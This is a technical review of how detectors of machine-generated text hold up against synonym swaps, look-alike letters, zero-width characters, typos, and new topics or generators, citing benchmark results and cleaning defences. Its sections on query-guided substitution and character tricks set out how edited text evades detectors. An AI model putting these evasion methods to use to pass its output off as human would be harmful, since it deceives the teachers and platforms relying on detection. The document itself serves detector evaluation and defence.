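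Shill and Nandi measured how far the scores moved, in units of the gap between the average human and machine scores on clean text. That gap is 1.0 in the example, so the example's shifts of −0.9 and −0.4 are on the same scale. Negative values mean the scores moved toward the human side. The last column gives the gap that remains when both human and machine text contain substituted synonyms.

| Detector | Shift, machine texts | Shift, human texts | Remaining gap |
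|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | −0.90 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Binoculars | −0.74 | −0.30 | 0.56 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | −1.01 | −0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | −1.14 | −0.74 | 0.60 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | −1.10 | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Lastde | −0.78 | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.93 | −0.77 | 0.84 |
| Log-rank | −0.90 | −0.73 | 0.83 |
| RADAR (neural) | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.90 |
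| RoBERTa (neural) | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.91 |

Scores shifted more for machine texts than for human texts with every detector, which supports the explanation that replacing a likely word lowers a text's probability more than replacing an unlikely one. Among the likelihood-based detectors, Shill and Nandi's statement that machine text moved more than twice as far is true only of Binoculars and Lastde. For log-likelihood, the ratio was about 1.2. The example is therefore about right for log-likelihood's shift on machine texts but understates its shift on human texts.

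These shifts also account for the AUROC figures. On a scale where clean human texts average 0 and clean machine texts average 1, replacing words with synonyms lowered the average log-likelihood score of machine texts to 0.07. That is about the same as unedited human texts, so the one-sided AUROC was 0.51, close to guessing. When words in the human texts were replaced too, their average also fell, and AUROC was 0.73, almost as high as on clean text.

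So the scores can still help distinguish human from machine text, but not at the old threshold. A lower threshold would help only if the person checking knew which texts contained substitutions. In the example, a threshold of −3.15 would separate the two edited texts, but it would also flag the unedited human text at −3.0.

Synonym substitution causes almost no false accusations, because it moves the scores of human texts away from the detection threshold. The likelihood-based detectors flagged at most 0.3% of human texts with synonyms substituted, whereas Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts paraphrased by DIPPER. A student who replaces words in an essay with synonyms is, if anything, less likely to trigger one of these likelihood-based detectors.

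The damage also depends on how much extreme values can change a detector's score. In a 100-token text, one word with rank 20,000 adds 200 to the average rank but only 0.1 to the average log-rank. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* shows this difference in a test that replaced a fifth of each machine text, at random positions, with passages of human text rather than synonyms. Detection at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 71% to 0.1% for average rank, from 67% to 12% for average log-rank, and from 92% to 59% for Binoculars.

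### Why neural detectors react less

The neural detectors' scores may shift so little because these detectors also use features that synonyms don't change, such as sentence structure, and because an arbitrary new word can either raise or lower the score. Many small changes in both directions largely cancel out, whereas nearly all the changes to a likelihood-based score go in the same direction. This explanation is more likely than Shill and Nandi's, which is that neural detectors rely on word choice and style and that synonyms leave both intact. Replacing a fifth of the words does change word choice.

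Whether synonyms raise or lower the detection rate can also depend on the detector's training data. In Dugan and colleagues' test, synonyms raised the rate from 56.7% to 79.4% for a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2's output. BERT chose the synonyms, and the researchers point out that it dates from the same period as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and learned from similar data. They suggest that the substitutions accidentally made the texts more like the detector's training examples. If so, the substitutions might also make the detector flag more human texts, but these figures cover only machine texts.

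Neural detectors are sometimes less stable than this. In Shill and Nandi's tests, DetectRL's word-level attack cut RoBERTa's detection rate from 17% to 2% and RADAR's from 41% to 28%. The attack seems harsher on detectors in general, since it also cut Binoculars' rate from 73% to 21% and log-likelihood's from 42% to almost zero. RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.69 when only the machine texts were edited but stayed at 0.83 when the human texts were edited too, so most of the drop came from a shift in scores that editing also causes in human texts.

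### Blind and query-guided substitution

RAID's program is blind: it makes one set of replacements and never sees a detector's score. A query-guided program tries a replacement, checks the score, and keeps the change if it helps. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which concerns text classifiers in general, gives a definition that makes the difference precise. For a text of $N$ words, let $S(w_i)$ be the set of acceptable synonyms for word $w_i$, chosen as its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The set of all possible edited texts is then:

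$$S_{\text{adv}}(x)=\{\langle w_1',\dots,w_N'\rangle : w_i'\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\}$$

If each of 20 words in a text has four possible synonyms, substitution can produce $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion, including the original. A blind attack tests a detector on one of these versions, while a query-guided attack searches for one that reverses the detector's classification. A detector can therefore classify nearly all the versions correctly and still fail against a query-guided attack. To certify that the detector is robust, its developers would have to show that it classifies every version correctly.

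Suppose a neural detector gives a machine text a 0.8 probability of being machine-written. The difference between the network's two outputs, $z_1-z_0$, is then about 1.39, and the verdict changes if it falls below zero. Suppose also that each of 20 replacements moves the difference by 0.1. If the replacements are blind, each moves it up or down at random, so the total change averages zero, with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{20}\approx 0.45$, and the verdict almost never changes. If a query-guided program can find a synonym that lowers the score for each of the 20 words, the difference falls by $20\times 0.1=2.0$, to −0.61. The probability drops to 0.35, and the text passes as human.

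A likelihood-based detector is easy to fool even without feedback, but feedback might still let an evader succeed with fewer replacements.

Feedback from the detector can also help an attacker make human writing look machine-generated. In one example from Crothers and colleagues, the attack program changed a human-written passage until the classifier labelled it as machine text. Replacing words without feedback rarely causes a likelihood-based detector to make this mistake.

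### Why the 2022 and 2026 results differ

Crothers and colleagues (2022) found that word replacement reversed 96% of the neural detector's correct verdicts but only 16% of the statistical detector's, while Shill and Nandi found that synonyms hurt statistical detectors more than neural ones. These results seem to conflict mainly because the studies tested different kinds of statistical detector. Crothers and colleagues' detector relied mostly on readability formulas and word-frequency patterns, which one-for-one replacement changes little, whereas Shill and Nandi's all use token probabilities. Neither study tested the other's kind, so their findings on statistical detectors are compatible.

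The neural results differ for other reasons. Unlike RAID's, Crothers and colleagues' attack program had access to the classifier's confidence. Their classifier also used embeddings from a public model not trained for detection, whereas Shill and Nandi's RoBERTa and RADAR were both trained on human and machine texts. Crothers and colleagues' classifier was only 78% accurate before the attack, so many of the texts it classified correctly may have been close to its decision boundary, where a small shift can reverse the classification.

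Neither study ran the same neural detector under both blind and query-guided substitution, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. The 2026 results don't show that RADAR would withstand a program that checks the detector's score after every change, nor do the 2022 results show that an ordinary writer's synonyms would defeat a neural detector.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* concludes from tests with paraphrasing and look-alike letters that a detector's robustness depends on its features, not on whether it was trained on labelled examples. Synonym replacement affects counted features and token probabilities very differently, which supports the claim that features matter. However, evidence from newer machine-generated texts suggests that training matters too.

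### When a language model swaps the words

To build the MOSAIC benchmark, Li and colleagues had recent language models such as GPT-5.4 rewrite human texts under prompts meant to defeat detectors. In one category, they prompted the models to make controlled synonym swaps that would disguise the statistical signs of machine writing. The table gives each detector's AUROC on these texts.

| Detector | How it works | AUROC |
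|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Fixed formula | 0.306 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Fixed formula | 0.345 |
| Binoculars | Fixed formula | 0.347 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | Neural | 0.468 |
| RoBERTa, larger | Neural | 0.471 |
| ImBD | Formula with a trained scoring model | 0.619 |
| NeuroStat | Trained on probabilities and internal vectors | 0.805 |
| DetectAnyLLM | Formula with a trained scoring model | 0.812 |

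An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text. Fast-DetectGPT rated a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text only 34.5% of the time. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.655 here, but the detector would then fail on ordinary machine text. The rewritten texts were apparently less predictable than the human originals, perhaps because the models replaced common words with rarer ones.

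Log-rank had an AUROC of 0.699 in the same test, but Li and colleagues seem to have scored it in the opposite direction from log-likelihood. The two methods usually rank texts in much the same order, yet their AUROCs here add up to almost exactly 1. Log-rank's higher score therefore probably reflects an inverted ranking rather than robustness.

MOSAIC doesn't include these machine texts as they were before synonym swapping, so it can't show how much the swapping lowered each score. But Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did worse on the swapped texts than on any other category. The two RoBERTa detectors never scored above 0.58 in any of the eight categories, so their results here show general weakness rather than a particular problem with synonyms. Shen and colleagues got much better results from RoBERTa on another benchmark after training it on a similar set of 500 pairs, which suggests that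 the details of training matter a lot.

ImBD had an AUROC of 0.619, compared with 0.345 for the similar but untrained Fast-DetectGPT, which suggests that training can make a probability-based score more robust to synonyms. Li and colleagues' tests of partial versions of NeuroStat support this. A version trained only on token probabilities and related statistics reached 0.760, and one trained only on internal vectors reached 0.700, although neither was trained on this kind of attack. Token probabilities therefore still contain useful evidence after synonym swapping, but a fixed average loses most of it.

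### Meaning, and why software can't restore the original words

In Shill and Nandi's sample, synonyms preserved meaning better than paraphrasing did (an average similarity of 0.92 against 0.87), but they can still introduce factual errors. In one of Crothers and colleagues' examples, a man "who grew up in Mississippi" became one who grew up in Biloxi, a city in that state. The new sentence stays on topic and reads naturally, but its claim is more specific and may be false.

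Cleaning software can remove invisible characters because they don't belong in the text, but it has little effect on synonyms, which are ordinary words. Shill and Nandi measured the similarity between edited texts and their originals using overlapping three-character sequences. The similarity was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after it, and cleaning restored none of the texts exactly. Mady and colleagues likewise describe the effect of their preprocessing on synonym substitution as "limited", and give the example of "test" becoming "examination".

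A program that finds "examination" in a text can't determine whether the word is the writer's own or a replacement for "test", "exam" or "inspection". Changing every "examination" to "test" to undo possible substitutions would also alter unedited human writing. If "test" were the more common word, the change would make that writing more predictable, and a likelihood-based detector would be more likely to flag it.

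## What do misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters do to each family?

Swapping a letter for a look-alike or inserting an invisible character can shift a detector's score more than replacing a fifth of the words, even though readers can't see the change. Language models work from the numeric codes that computers store for each character, and two letters that look the same can have different codes.

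### How an unseen change breaks up words

A tokenizer splits text into tokens by matching it against a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the character sequences that most often occur side by side in a large collection of text, so a common word such as "paper" becomes a single token. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks identical to the Latin "a" but has a different code. If it replaces the Latin letter in "paper", the tokenizer finds no match for the whole word and splits it into smaller tokens, perhaps "p", the Cyrillic letter and "per". Inserting a zero-width space, an invisible character that marks where a long word may break across lines, also splits a word into smaller tokens.

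In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) measured how these changes affect the token counts of texts from RAID. Texts with look-alike letters averaged 489 tokens, compared with 327 after software restored the letters. Texts with zero-width spaces averaged 506 tokens, compared with 279 after the software removed the spaces. The models in this test read at most 512 tokens, so the increase from zero-width spaces was probably much larger than measured, and the detector scored only the opening of many texts.

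A misspelling such as "realy" can also make a tokenizer split a word, but ordinary noise affects few words. RAID's misspellings change about 1% of words and its capitalization changes affect about 5%, while its zero-width spaces appear throughout the text.

### Ordinary noise

The table gives the share of RAID's machine texts that each detector caught in Shill and Nandi's tests, at the threshold that flags 1% of clean human texts.

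| Detector | Clean | Misspellings | Dropped articles | Changed capitals | Added line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 72% | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 65% | 57% | 52% | 67% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 53% | 47% | 40% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 33% | 20% | 15% | 33% |
| Lastde | 41% | 34% | 27% | 16% | 36% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 19% | 17% | 16% | 19% |
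| Log-rank | 23% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| RADAR (neural) | 24% | 22% | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 23% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 1% |

No detector lost more than 17% of its detections to misspellings, and none of these changes led any detector to flag more than 2% of human texts. Changing capitals reduced detection more, partly because it affects more words. La Cava and Tagarelli give another reason, which is that the tokenizer treats "the" and "THE" as different tokens. In their own tests on RAID, Binoculars missed 0.7% of misspelled machine texts and 5.8% of those with changed capitals, while Fast-DetectGPT missed 5.0% and 17.5%.

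Adding extra line breaks between sentences, with no other change, made the RoBERTa detector miss nearly all the machine-generated text it had caught before. The detector was trained on human and ChatGPT answers to questions, and the two sets of answers may have differed in layout.

These results apply to light noise. In the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, typos did much more damage, and the pattern was similar whether the typos added, dropped, replaced or swapped letters.

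### Changes to the encoding

The results are much worse, and vary much more, when the edit changes how the computer stores the text. The next table, from the same tests, includes the share of human texts flagged after the same edit. No detector flagged more than 1% of human texts after extra spaces were added.

| Detector | Machine caught, extra spaces | Machine caught, look-alikes | Human flagged, look-alikes | Machine caught, invisible | Human flagged, invisible |
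|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 62% | 16% | 0% | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 49% | 8% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 37% | 23% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 9% | 61% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Lastde | 37% | 69% | 71% | 22% | 10% |
| Log-likelihood | 14% | 11% | 0% | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 16% | 10% | 0% | 79% | 81% |
| RADAR (neural) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
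| RoBERTa (neural) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both neural detectors missed every machine text after either kind of character change, but for different reasons. RoBERTa scored the altered machine texts below almost all clean human texts (one-sided AUROCs of 0.08 for look-alikes and 0.02 for invisible characters). RADAR scored them above most clean human texts (0.91 and 0.96), but still below the strict threshold. That is why look-alike letters lowered RADAR's detection rate only from 70.9% to 59.3% when Dugan and colleagues allowed a 5% false-positive rate. When Shill and Nandi altered the human texts too, neither detector could tell human from machine text much better than chance. RADAR's AUROC was 0.57 after either change, and RoBERTa's was 0.55 for look-alikes and 0.47 for invisible characters.

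Creo and Pudasaini (2024) offer an explanation for this in *SilverSpeak*. They plotted the internal vectors of another RoBERTa-based detector and found that clean human and clean machine texts formed separate groups, while human and machine texts with look-alike letters were mixed together in a third. The detector had never trained on anything in that region, so whether it labels the whole group human or machine is largely accidental.

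This weakness in neural detectors comes from training without these edits. Cui and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model on RAID texts that included them, and it caught 97 of 98 machine texts with look-alike letters or zero-width spaces, at a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of human texts.

Feature-based detectors have had little testing against these changes, but the software that counts their features takes the altered characters as input. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports that a program for extracting verbs usually ran without an error on text with many look-alike letters, but the verbs it found overlapped by only 30% with those in the original text.

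### Why the scoring model changes the direction

Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with the two Falcon-7B models that its developers recommend. On clean RAID texts this version was slightly better than the GPT-Neo one, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.828. But it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, while the GPT-Neo version flagged 2%. For look-alike letters, the figures were 23% and 1%.

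They conclude that a stronger detector wrongly flags more human texts, but their other results don't fit this pattern. With look-alike letters, the version using GPT-2, which was the weakest on clean text, flagged 70% of human texts.

The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. GPT-Neo, GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 share one and so receive identical tokens, yet with look-alike letters they flagged 1%, 13% and 70% of human texts. Falcon differs from GPT-Neo in its tokenizer, but also in size, training data and set-up. According to *DAMASHA* (2025), a paper on texts of mixed authorship, the Falcon version uses one model to supply alternative tokens and another to score them, while GPT-Neo does both jobs.

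The detector's formula also matters. When both detectors used GPT-Neo as the scoring model, invisible characters made log-likelihood flag 98% of human texts, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 2%. The arithmetic of the two formulas may explain the difference, though Shill and Nandi did not test the cause.

Take the human text from the earlier example, with 100 tokens, a mean log-probability of −3.0 and a threshold of −2.5. Suppose it has 450 characters, and that inserting an invisible character after each one produces 900 tokens. The model soon picks up the pattern, so each invisible character is almost certain (−0.01), while each visible one costs perhaps −2. The new mean is:

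$$\frac{450\times(-0.01)+450\times(-2)}{900}\approx -1.0$$

The text's total log-likelihood has dropped from −300 to about −905, so the text as a whole is much harder to predict. But so many of its tokens are easy to guess that the average has risen past the threshold, and the log-likelihood detector flags the text as machine-written.

Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the log-probability that the model expected, so a token that everyone could guess should count for little. How little depends on the model's confidence. If one model gives the invisible character a probability of $r$ at each of $n$ positions, gives the rest to one other token, and the invisible character always appears, those positions alone produce a score of

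$$\sqrt{\frac{n(1-r)}{r}}$$

Over 100 positions, this is 3.3 when $r=0.9$, which is a typical score for machine text, but only 1.0 when $r=0.99$. Two models that have both learned the pattern, one slightly more strongly than the other, could therefore put the same text on opposite sides of a threshold.

The threshold can also reverse a result. Cui and colleagues tested Binoculars with the same Falcon models as Shill and Nandi, and found that zero-width spaces cut its detection rate from 75.5% to 2.0%, whereas Shill and Nandi saw it rise from 74% to 80%. These findings are probably compatible, because the two tests used different thresholds. Lower Binoculars scores indicate machine text, and the altered machine texts in Cui and colleagues' test averaged 0.85. Their threshold, set to flag 0.1% of human texts, was about 0.80, so a text scoring 0.85 passed as human. The same score would count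 as machine-written under Shill and Nandi's threshold of 0.869.

### Cleaning the text first

Most of these failures disappear if software cleans the text before the detector scores it. Shill and Nandi's program deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes with the letters they imitate, and then applies the standard NFKC conversion, which turns variant forms such as full-width letters into plain ones. It also reduces each run of spaces to a single space.

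Without changing the thresholds, they compared detection on cleaned texts with detection on texts that nobody had altered:

- After invisible characters, all nine detectors recovered fully, and log-likelihood's false flags on human texts fell from 98% to 1%.
- After look-alike letters, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its clean level.
- After extra spaces, it returned to between 90% and 100%, but only with the step that collapses spaces. Without that step, RoBERTa still caught nothing.

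NFKC alone doesn't repair look-alikes, because a Cyrillic letter is a separate character, not a variant of a Latin one. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, 41% of machine texts with look-alike letters got past a RoBERTa detector, with or without NFKC. Adding a table of look-alikes cut that to 2%.

A short table of look-alikes can work better than a long one. Shill and Nandi compared their own list of 47 look-alikes, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek, with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's official list that map to basic Latin characters. The short list reversed 99.3% of the substitutions in RAID and the long one 99.9%, but the long list altered 15% of the unedited documents, compared with 3% for the short list. The long list also sometimes restored the wrong letter, such as a lowercase "l" for a capital "I", which turns "It" into "lt" and makes the tokenizer split the word.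 Recovery was lower with the long list for four detectors, including RoBERTa (81% of clean detection instead of 94%). The long list also led four detectors to flag more clean human texts, while the short list caused no such increase.

The long list works better against substitutions that the short list wasn't built for. On DetectRL, which uses a wider range of characters, the long list reversed 98% of the substitutions and the short list reversed 62%. Whoever runs the detector therefore has to guess which characters will turn up.

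Cui and colleagues' results support using a short list. Cleaning texts with their list of 37 look-alike letters and seven punctuation marks raised Binoculars' detection rate from 4% to 56% on texts with look-alikes and from 2% to 62% on texts with zero-width spaces. Both improved rates are below the 75.5% for unedited texts, but each group had only about 50 texts, and the texts differed between groups. Cleaning added no false positives among 7,521 human documents.

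### Other languages

*Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test outside English, covering 37 detectors, 11 languages and ten ways of altering a text. Look-alike letters were the most effective way to evade detection. One program that inserted them got an average of 57% of previously caught machine texts past the detectors, compared with 34% for the best paraphraser. Its success rate was 77% in English and 11% in Chinese, presumably because Chinese text contains few letters to swap. Averaged over eight of the alterations, statistical detectors lost somewhat more AUROC than neural ones, but the margins of error were wide. The study predates most current models and omits Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. It also left the human texts unaltered, so it doesn't measure how often these changes cause human writing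 to be flagged as machine-generated.

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in eight languages on text from later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, a mix of character edits and zero-width characters lowered Binoculars' F1, averaged over the human and machine classes, from 0.60 to 0.36. A detector that flagged nothing would score 0.33. With thresholds chosen to balance false positives and false negatives, Binoculars scored 0.46 on the altered texts. A multilingual RoBERTa trained on the benchmark averaged 0.956 over eight tests, including this one, so it must have scored at least 0.65 here even if it scored perfectly on the other seven.

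Detectors can have similar trouble with unedited text in some languages. La Cava and Tagarelli found that Binoculars missed 0.3% of machine-written news in English, 76% in German and 100% in Russian and Arabic. They blame tokenizers that break these languages into small fragments. But scoring models trained mainly on English would also predict other languages poorly, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. Removing invisible characters is also riskier in some languages, since Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible joining characters in normal spelling.

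### What a score measures when nobody reports the cleaning

A published robustness figure depends on both the detector and any software that prepares the text. In Dugan and colleagues' tests of commercial detectors, look-alike letters lowered Originality's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3%, but GPTZero's only from 66.5% to 66.2%. GPTZero may have a more robust classifier, or it may replace the letters before classifying the text; it is unclear from these figures which explanation is right. Shill and Nandi argue that results for such edits measure "whether the text was processed, not how good the detector is".

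Even routine text preparation can change a detector's verdict. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, removed emphasis markers from a Russian text without changing its wording. This changed which parts the software counted as headings and which as prose, and a confident verdict of "machine" became "human".

Unreported cleaning can also distort comparisons between detectors. Averaged over RAID's eleven edits, La Cava and Tagarelli's detector missed 9% of machine texts and Binoculars missed 22%. Look-alike letters and zero-width spaces account for more than half of Binoculars' misses. If cleaning brought its miss rate on those two edits down to the 2% it had on unedited text, its average would fall to about 10%, close to the other detector's 9%.

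## Does robustness to edits carry over to new topics and new generators?

Robustness to edits and robustness to new kinds of text are separate properties, and the evidence so far does not show that one predicts the other. An edit changes a document but not its topic, author or generator. Under distribution shift, the documents are different ones. For example, a detector calibrated on news and ChatGPT's output might be used on student essays or text from a newly released model. The human-written texts, which determine the false-positive rate, often change too.

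For a score $S$, a population of texts $P$, a new population $Q$ and an edit that turns $x$ into $x_a$, the two average changes are:

$$\text{edit: }\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[S(x_a)-S(x)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{shift: }\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[S(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[S(x)\big]$$

A detector that holds up well against edits can still fail on new topics or generators, and the reverse is also possible. For example, synonyms and misspellings would hardly affect a detector that flagged every text without "I" or "my". It might separate Reddit posts from chatbot answers quite well, but it would also flag most human-written encyclopedia articles. Binoculars is closer to the opposite case, because its baseline adjusts to unusual subjects but synonym substitution cut its detection rate on RAID from 74% to 30%.

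Shift can also do harm that AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose human scores average 0 and machine scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of human texts and 75% of machine texts. If a new topic raises every score by 1.5, AUROC stays at 0.98 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. At the same threshold, the detector now flags 98% of machine texts, but also 20% of human texts.

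### Neural detectors on unfamiliar writing

Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on each of four benchmarks and tested each resulting model on all four. One benchmark consists of peer reviews from machine-learning conferences, and FAID of student theses and paper abstracts. MAGE and MIRAGE each mix several kinds of writing. The table gives AUROC, followed by the share of machine texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

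| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

The detector trained on peer reviews was almost perfect on other peer reviews but close to chance on MAGE. The detector trained on MAGE transferred much better to peer reviews, perhaps because peer reviews are narrow in scope and easy to classify. More training data did not guarantee better transfer. The MIRAGE detector, trained on only 1,000 texts, did better on peer reviews than the one trained on MAGE's far larger collection.

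Shen and colleagues chose the threshold separately on each test set, which also inflates these detection rates. In a separate experiment, they trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The generators stayed the same, so only the kind of writing was new. AUROC averaged 0.934, but a fixed threshold of 0.95 on the detector's probability that a text was machine-written would have wrongly flagged 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60%).

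The two results are compatible because most machine texts scored even higher. Of all the scores, 99.4% were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and about 31% of those confident classifications were wrong. That is roughly 3,080 errors, so nearly all of them were human texts labelled as machine-written. A school using the default threshold of 0.5 would have accused most of the human writers.

FAID, unusually, tests new topics and new generators separately. Its detectors classify texts as human, machine or mixed. One of them, RoBERTa, lost much more accuracy on a new kind of writing than on new generators. It was 93.7% accurate when both were familiar, 92.7% when only the generators were new, and 72.7% when only the kind of writing was new (essays for an English-language exam). When both were new, its accuracy was 67.7%.

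But detectors don't always do worse on a new topic. The MAGE detector averaged an AUROC of 0.988 on HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. Its AUROC also fell by only about 0.01 on MAGE's own set of new topics with GPT-4 as the generator, compared with 0.19 under paraphrasing. So the same detector can handle one change of topic or generator and fail on another.

### How far more data and a few examples help

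Training on pooled benchmarks helped only sometimes. Shen and colleagues held out one benchmark for testing and trained on the others together. On MIRAGE, the larger RoBERTa model trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.828 for the best detector trained on a single source. On FAID it scored 0.828, below the 0.920 from training on MIRAGE alone. On MAGE it scored only 0.610, and OpenAI's 2019 detector did better, at 0.725, because MAGE contains many texts from GPT-2-era models.

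A more direct remedy is to adapt the detector using labelled examples from the new domain. Shen and colleagues first trained a small set of weights so that a few updates would adapt them to any one of the source domains. They then made a few updates using ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. Across MAGE's ten held-out domains, this raised average detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 58.8% to 62.5%, though detection fell from 66.2% to 48.4% on answers from one Reddit forum. In a similar test on HC3, using 50 examples of each class instead of five made almost no difference.

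A blend of the original and adapted detectors did better, at 69.0%. If $p$ is the original detector's probability and $p'$ the adapted one's, the blend is:

$$\hat p = w\,p+(1-w)\,p',\qquad w=2\,|p-0.5|$$

The formula gives the original detector more weight when it is more confident, even if it is wrong. For a human text with $p=0.99$, $w$ is 0.98, so the blend stays between 0.970 and 0.990 whatever the adapted detector outputs. All 3,019 human texts that scored at least 0.95 would still score above 0.85. The blend can rank them below machine texts, which improves detection if a new threshold is chosen. At the default threshold, it would still flag them all.

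A larger set of target texts can help much more. Further training on FAID's validation essays raised accuracy on the unfamiliar writing from 72.7% to 91.5%. A teacher could gather such texts from past students, but a platform that receives writing on every subject could not gather them for each subject.

### The same threshold on different human writers

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) is closer to normal use because it keeps one threshold for every test. It trained BERT and RoBERTa on HC3 PLUS, which extends HC3 with translated, summarised and paraphrased texts, and tested them on M4, a benchmark with five English sources and eight generators.

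On HC3 PLUS's rewritten texts, the two detectors were almost level, with balanced accuracies of 86.0% and 86.6%. Their averages on M4 were also close, at 79.6% and 77.9%. But BERT flagged 42% of human arXiv texts and 10% of human Wikipedia texts, while RoBERTa flagged none of the arXiv texts and 52% of the Wikipedia texts. The detectors' scores on rewritten text did not predict which human writers each would misjudge.

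The paper also tested three existing detectors on M4, using thresholds set on HC3 PLUS. Fast-DetectGPT reached a balanced accuracy of 77.3%, log-rank 73.2% and RADAR 67.8%. RADAR scored lowest, although replacing words with synonyms had barely changed its AUROC in Shill and Nandi's tests.

Counted features seem to transfer fairly well when they supplement a neural detector. Adding 30 of them to BERT raised its average on M4 from 79.6% to 81.9%. In a similar detector built on DeBERTa, removing the readability features caused the largest drop, 1.65 points. Readability also withstood word replacement in the 2022 experiment by Crothers and colleagues, so for this kind of feature, robustness to edits may go together with robustness to new topics and generators. The evidence is thin, though. Retraining the DeBERTa detector from different random starting points moved its average by about one point,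 which is not much less than the 1.65-point drop. Kirichenko also cites a test of 284 features in which only measures of lexical density stayed stable across 27 models and ten domains.

The two families may tend to make different errors after a shift. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) compared BERT, trained on RAID, with Binoculars on M4 and on CHEAT, a collection of academic abstracts. The table gives the error rates implied by the paper's precision and recall if there were equal numbers of human and machine texts, an assumption that fits the reported accuracies.

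| Detector | Human flagged, CHEAT | Machine missed, CHEAT | Human flagged, M4 | Machine missed, M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46% | 1% | 26% | 41% |
| Binoculars | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 56% |

BERT flagged many human texts as machine-generated on both benchmarks. Binoculars flagged few, but it missed more than half of M4's machine texts. A school worried about false accusations would prefer Binoculars here, even though the two have similar accuracy on M4 (71% and 66%).

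### The generator gap in statistical detectors

A likelihood-based score can depend heavily on the generator, as the results for Binoculars on ChatGPT and MPT showed. Shill and Nandi tested all nine detectors on unedited RAID texts from eleven generators, each with greedy decoding and with sampling, for 22 combinations of generator and decoding method. The table gives each detector's AUROC on its best and worst combinations, and the largest loss from any edit applied only to the machine texts.

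| Detector | Best | Worst | Gap | Largest loss from an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 1.000 (ChatGPT) | 0.430 (MPT) | 0.570 | 0.181 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 1.000 (GPT-4) | 0.425 (MPT) | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 1.000 (GPT-2) | 0.373 (Mistral) | 0.627 | 0.321 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.973 (GPT-3) | 0.368 (Mistral) | 0.605 | 0.248 |
| Lastde | 0.999 (GPT-2) | 0.400 (GPT-4) | 0.599 | 0.290 |
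| Log-likelihood | 0.978 (GPT-2) | 0.334 (MPT) | 0.644 | 0.238 |
| Log-rank | 0.988 (GPT-2) | 0.348 (MPT) | 0.640 | 0.236 |
| RADAR (neural) | 0.971 (GPT-4) | 0.597 (Mistral) | 0.374 | 0.017 |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 0.943 (Mistral-Chat) | 0.321 (MPT) | 0.622 | 0.705 |

For every detector except RoBERTa, the gap between its best and worst generators was larger than its worst loss from an edit. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the loss from an edit is measured from an average over all generators, not from the best one. Binoculars fell 0.424 below that average on its worst generator, more than twice its loss from synonyms. By this measure, the other seven detectors also lost more to their worst generator than to their worst edit.

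The name "generator gap" is slightly misleading. Every best result came from greedy decoding and every worst one from sampling, so some of the gap reflects the decoding method rather than the generator. Each combination also had only about 33 machine texts, and the highest and lowest of 22 noisy estimates tend to be further apart than the true values.

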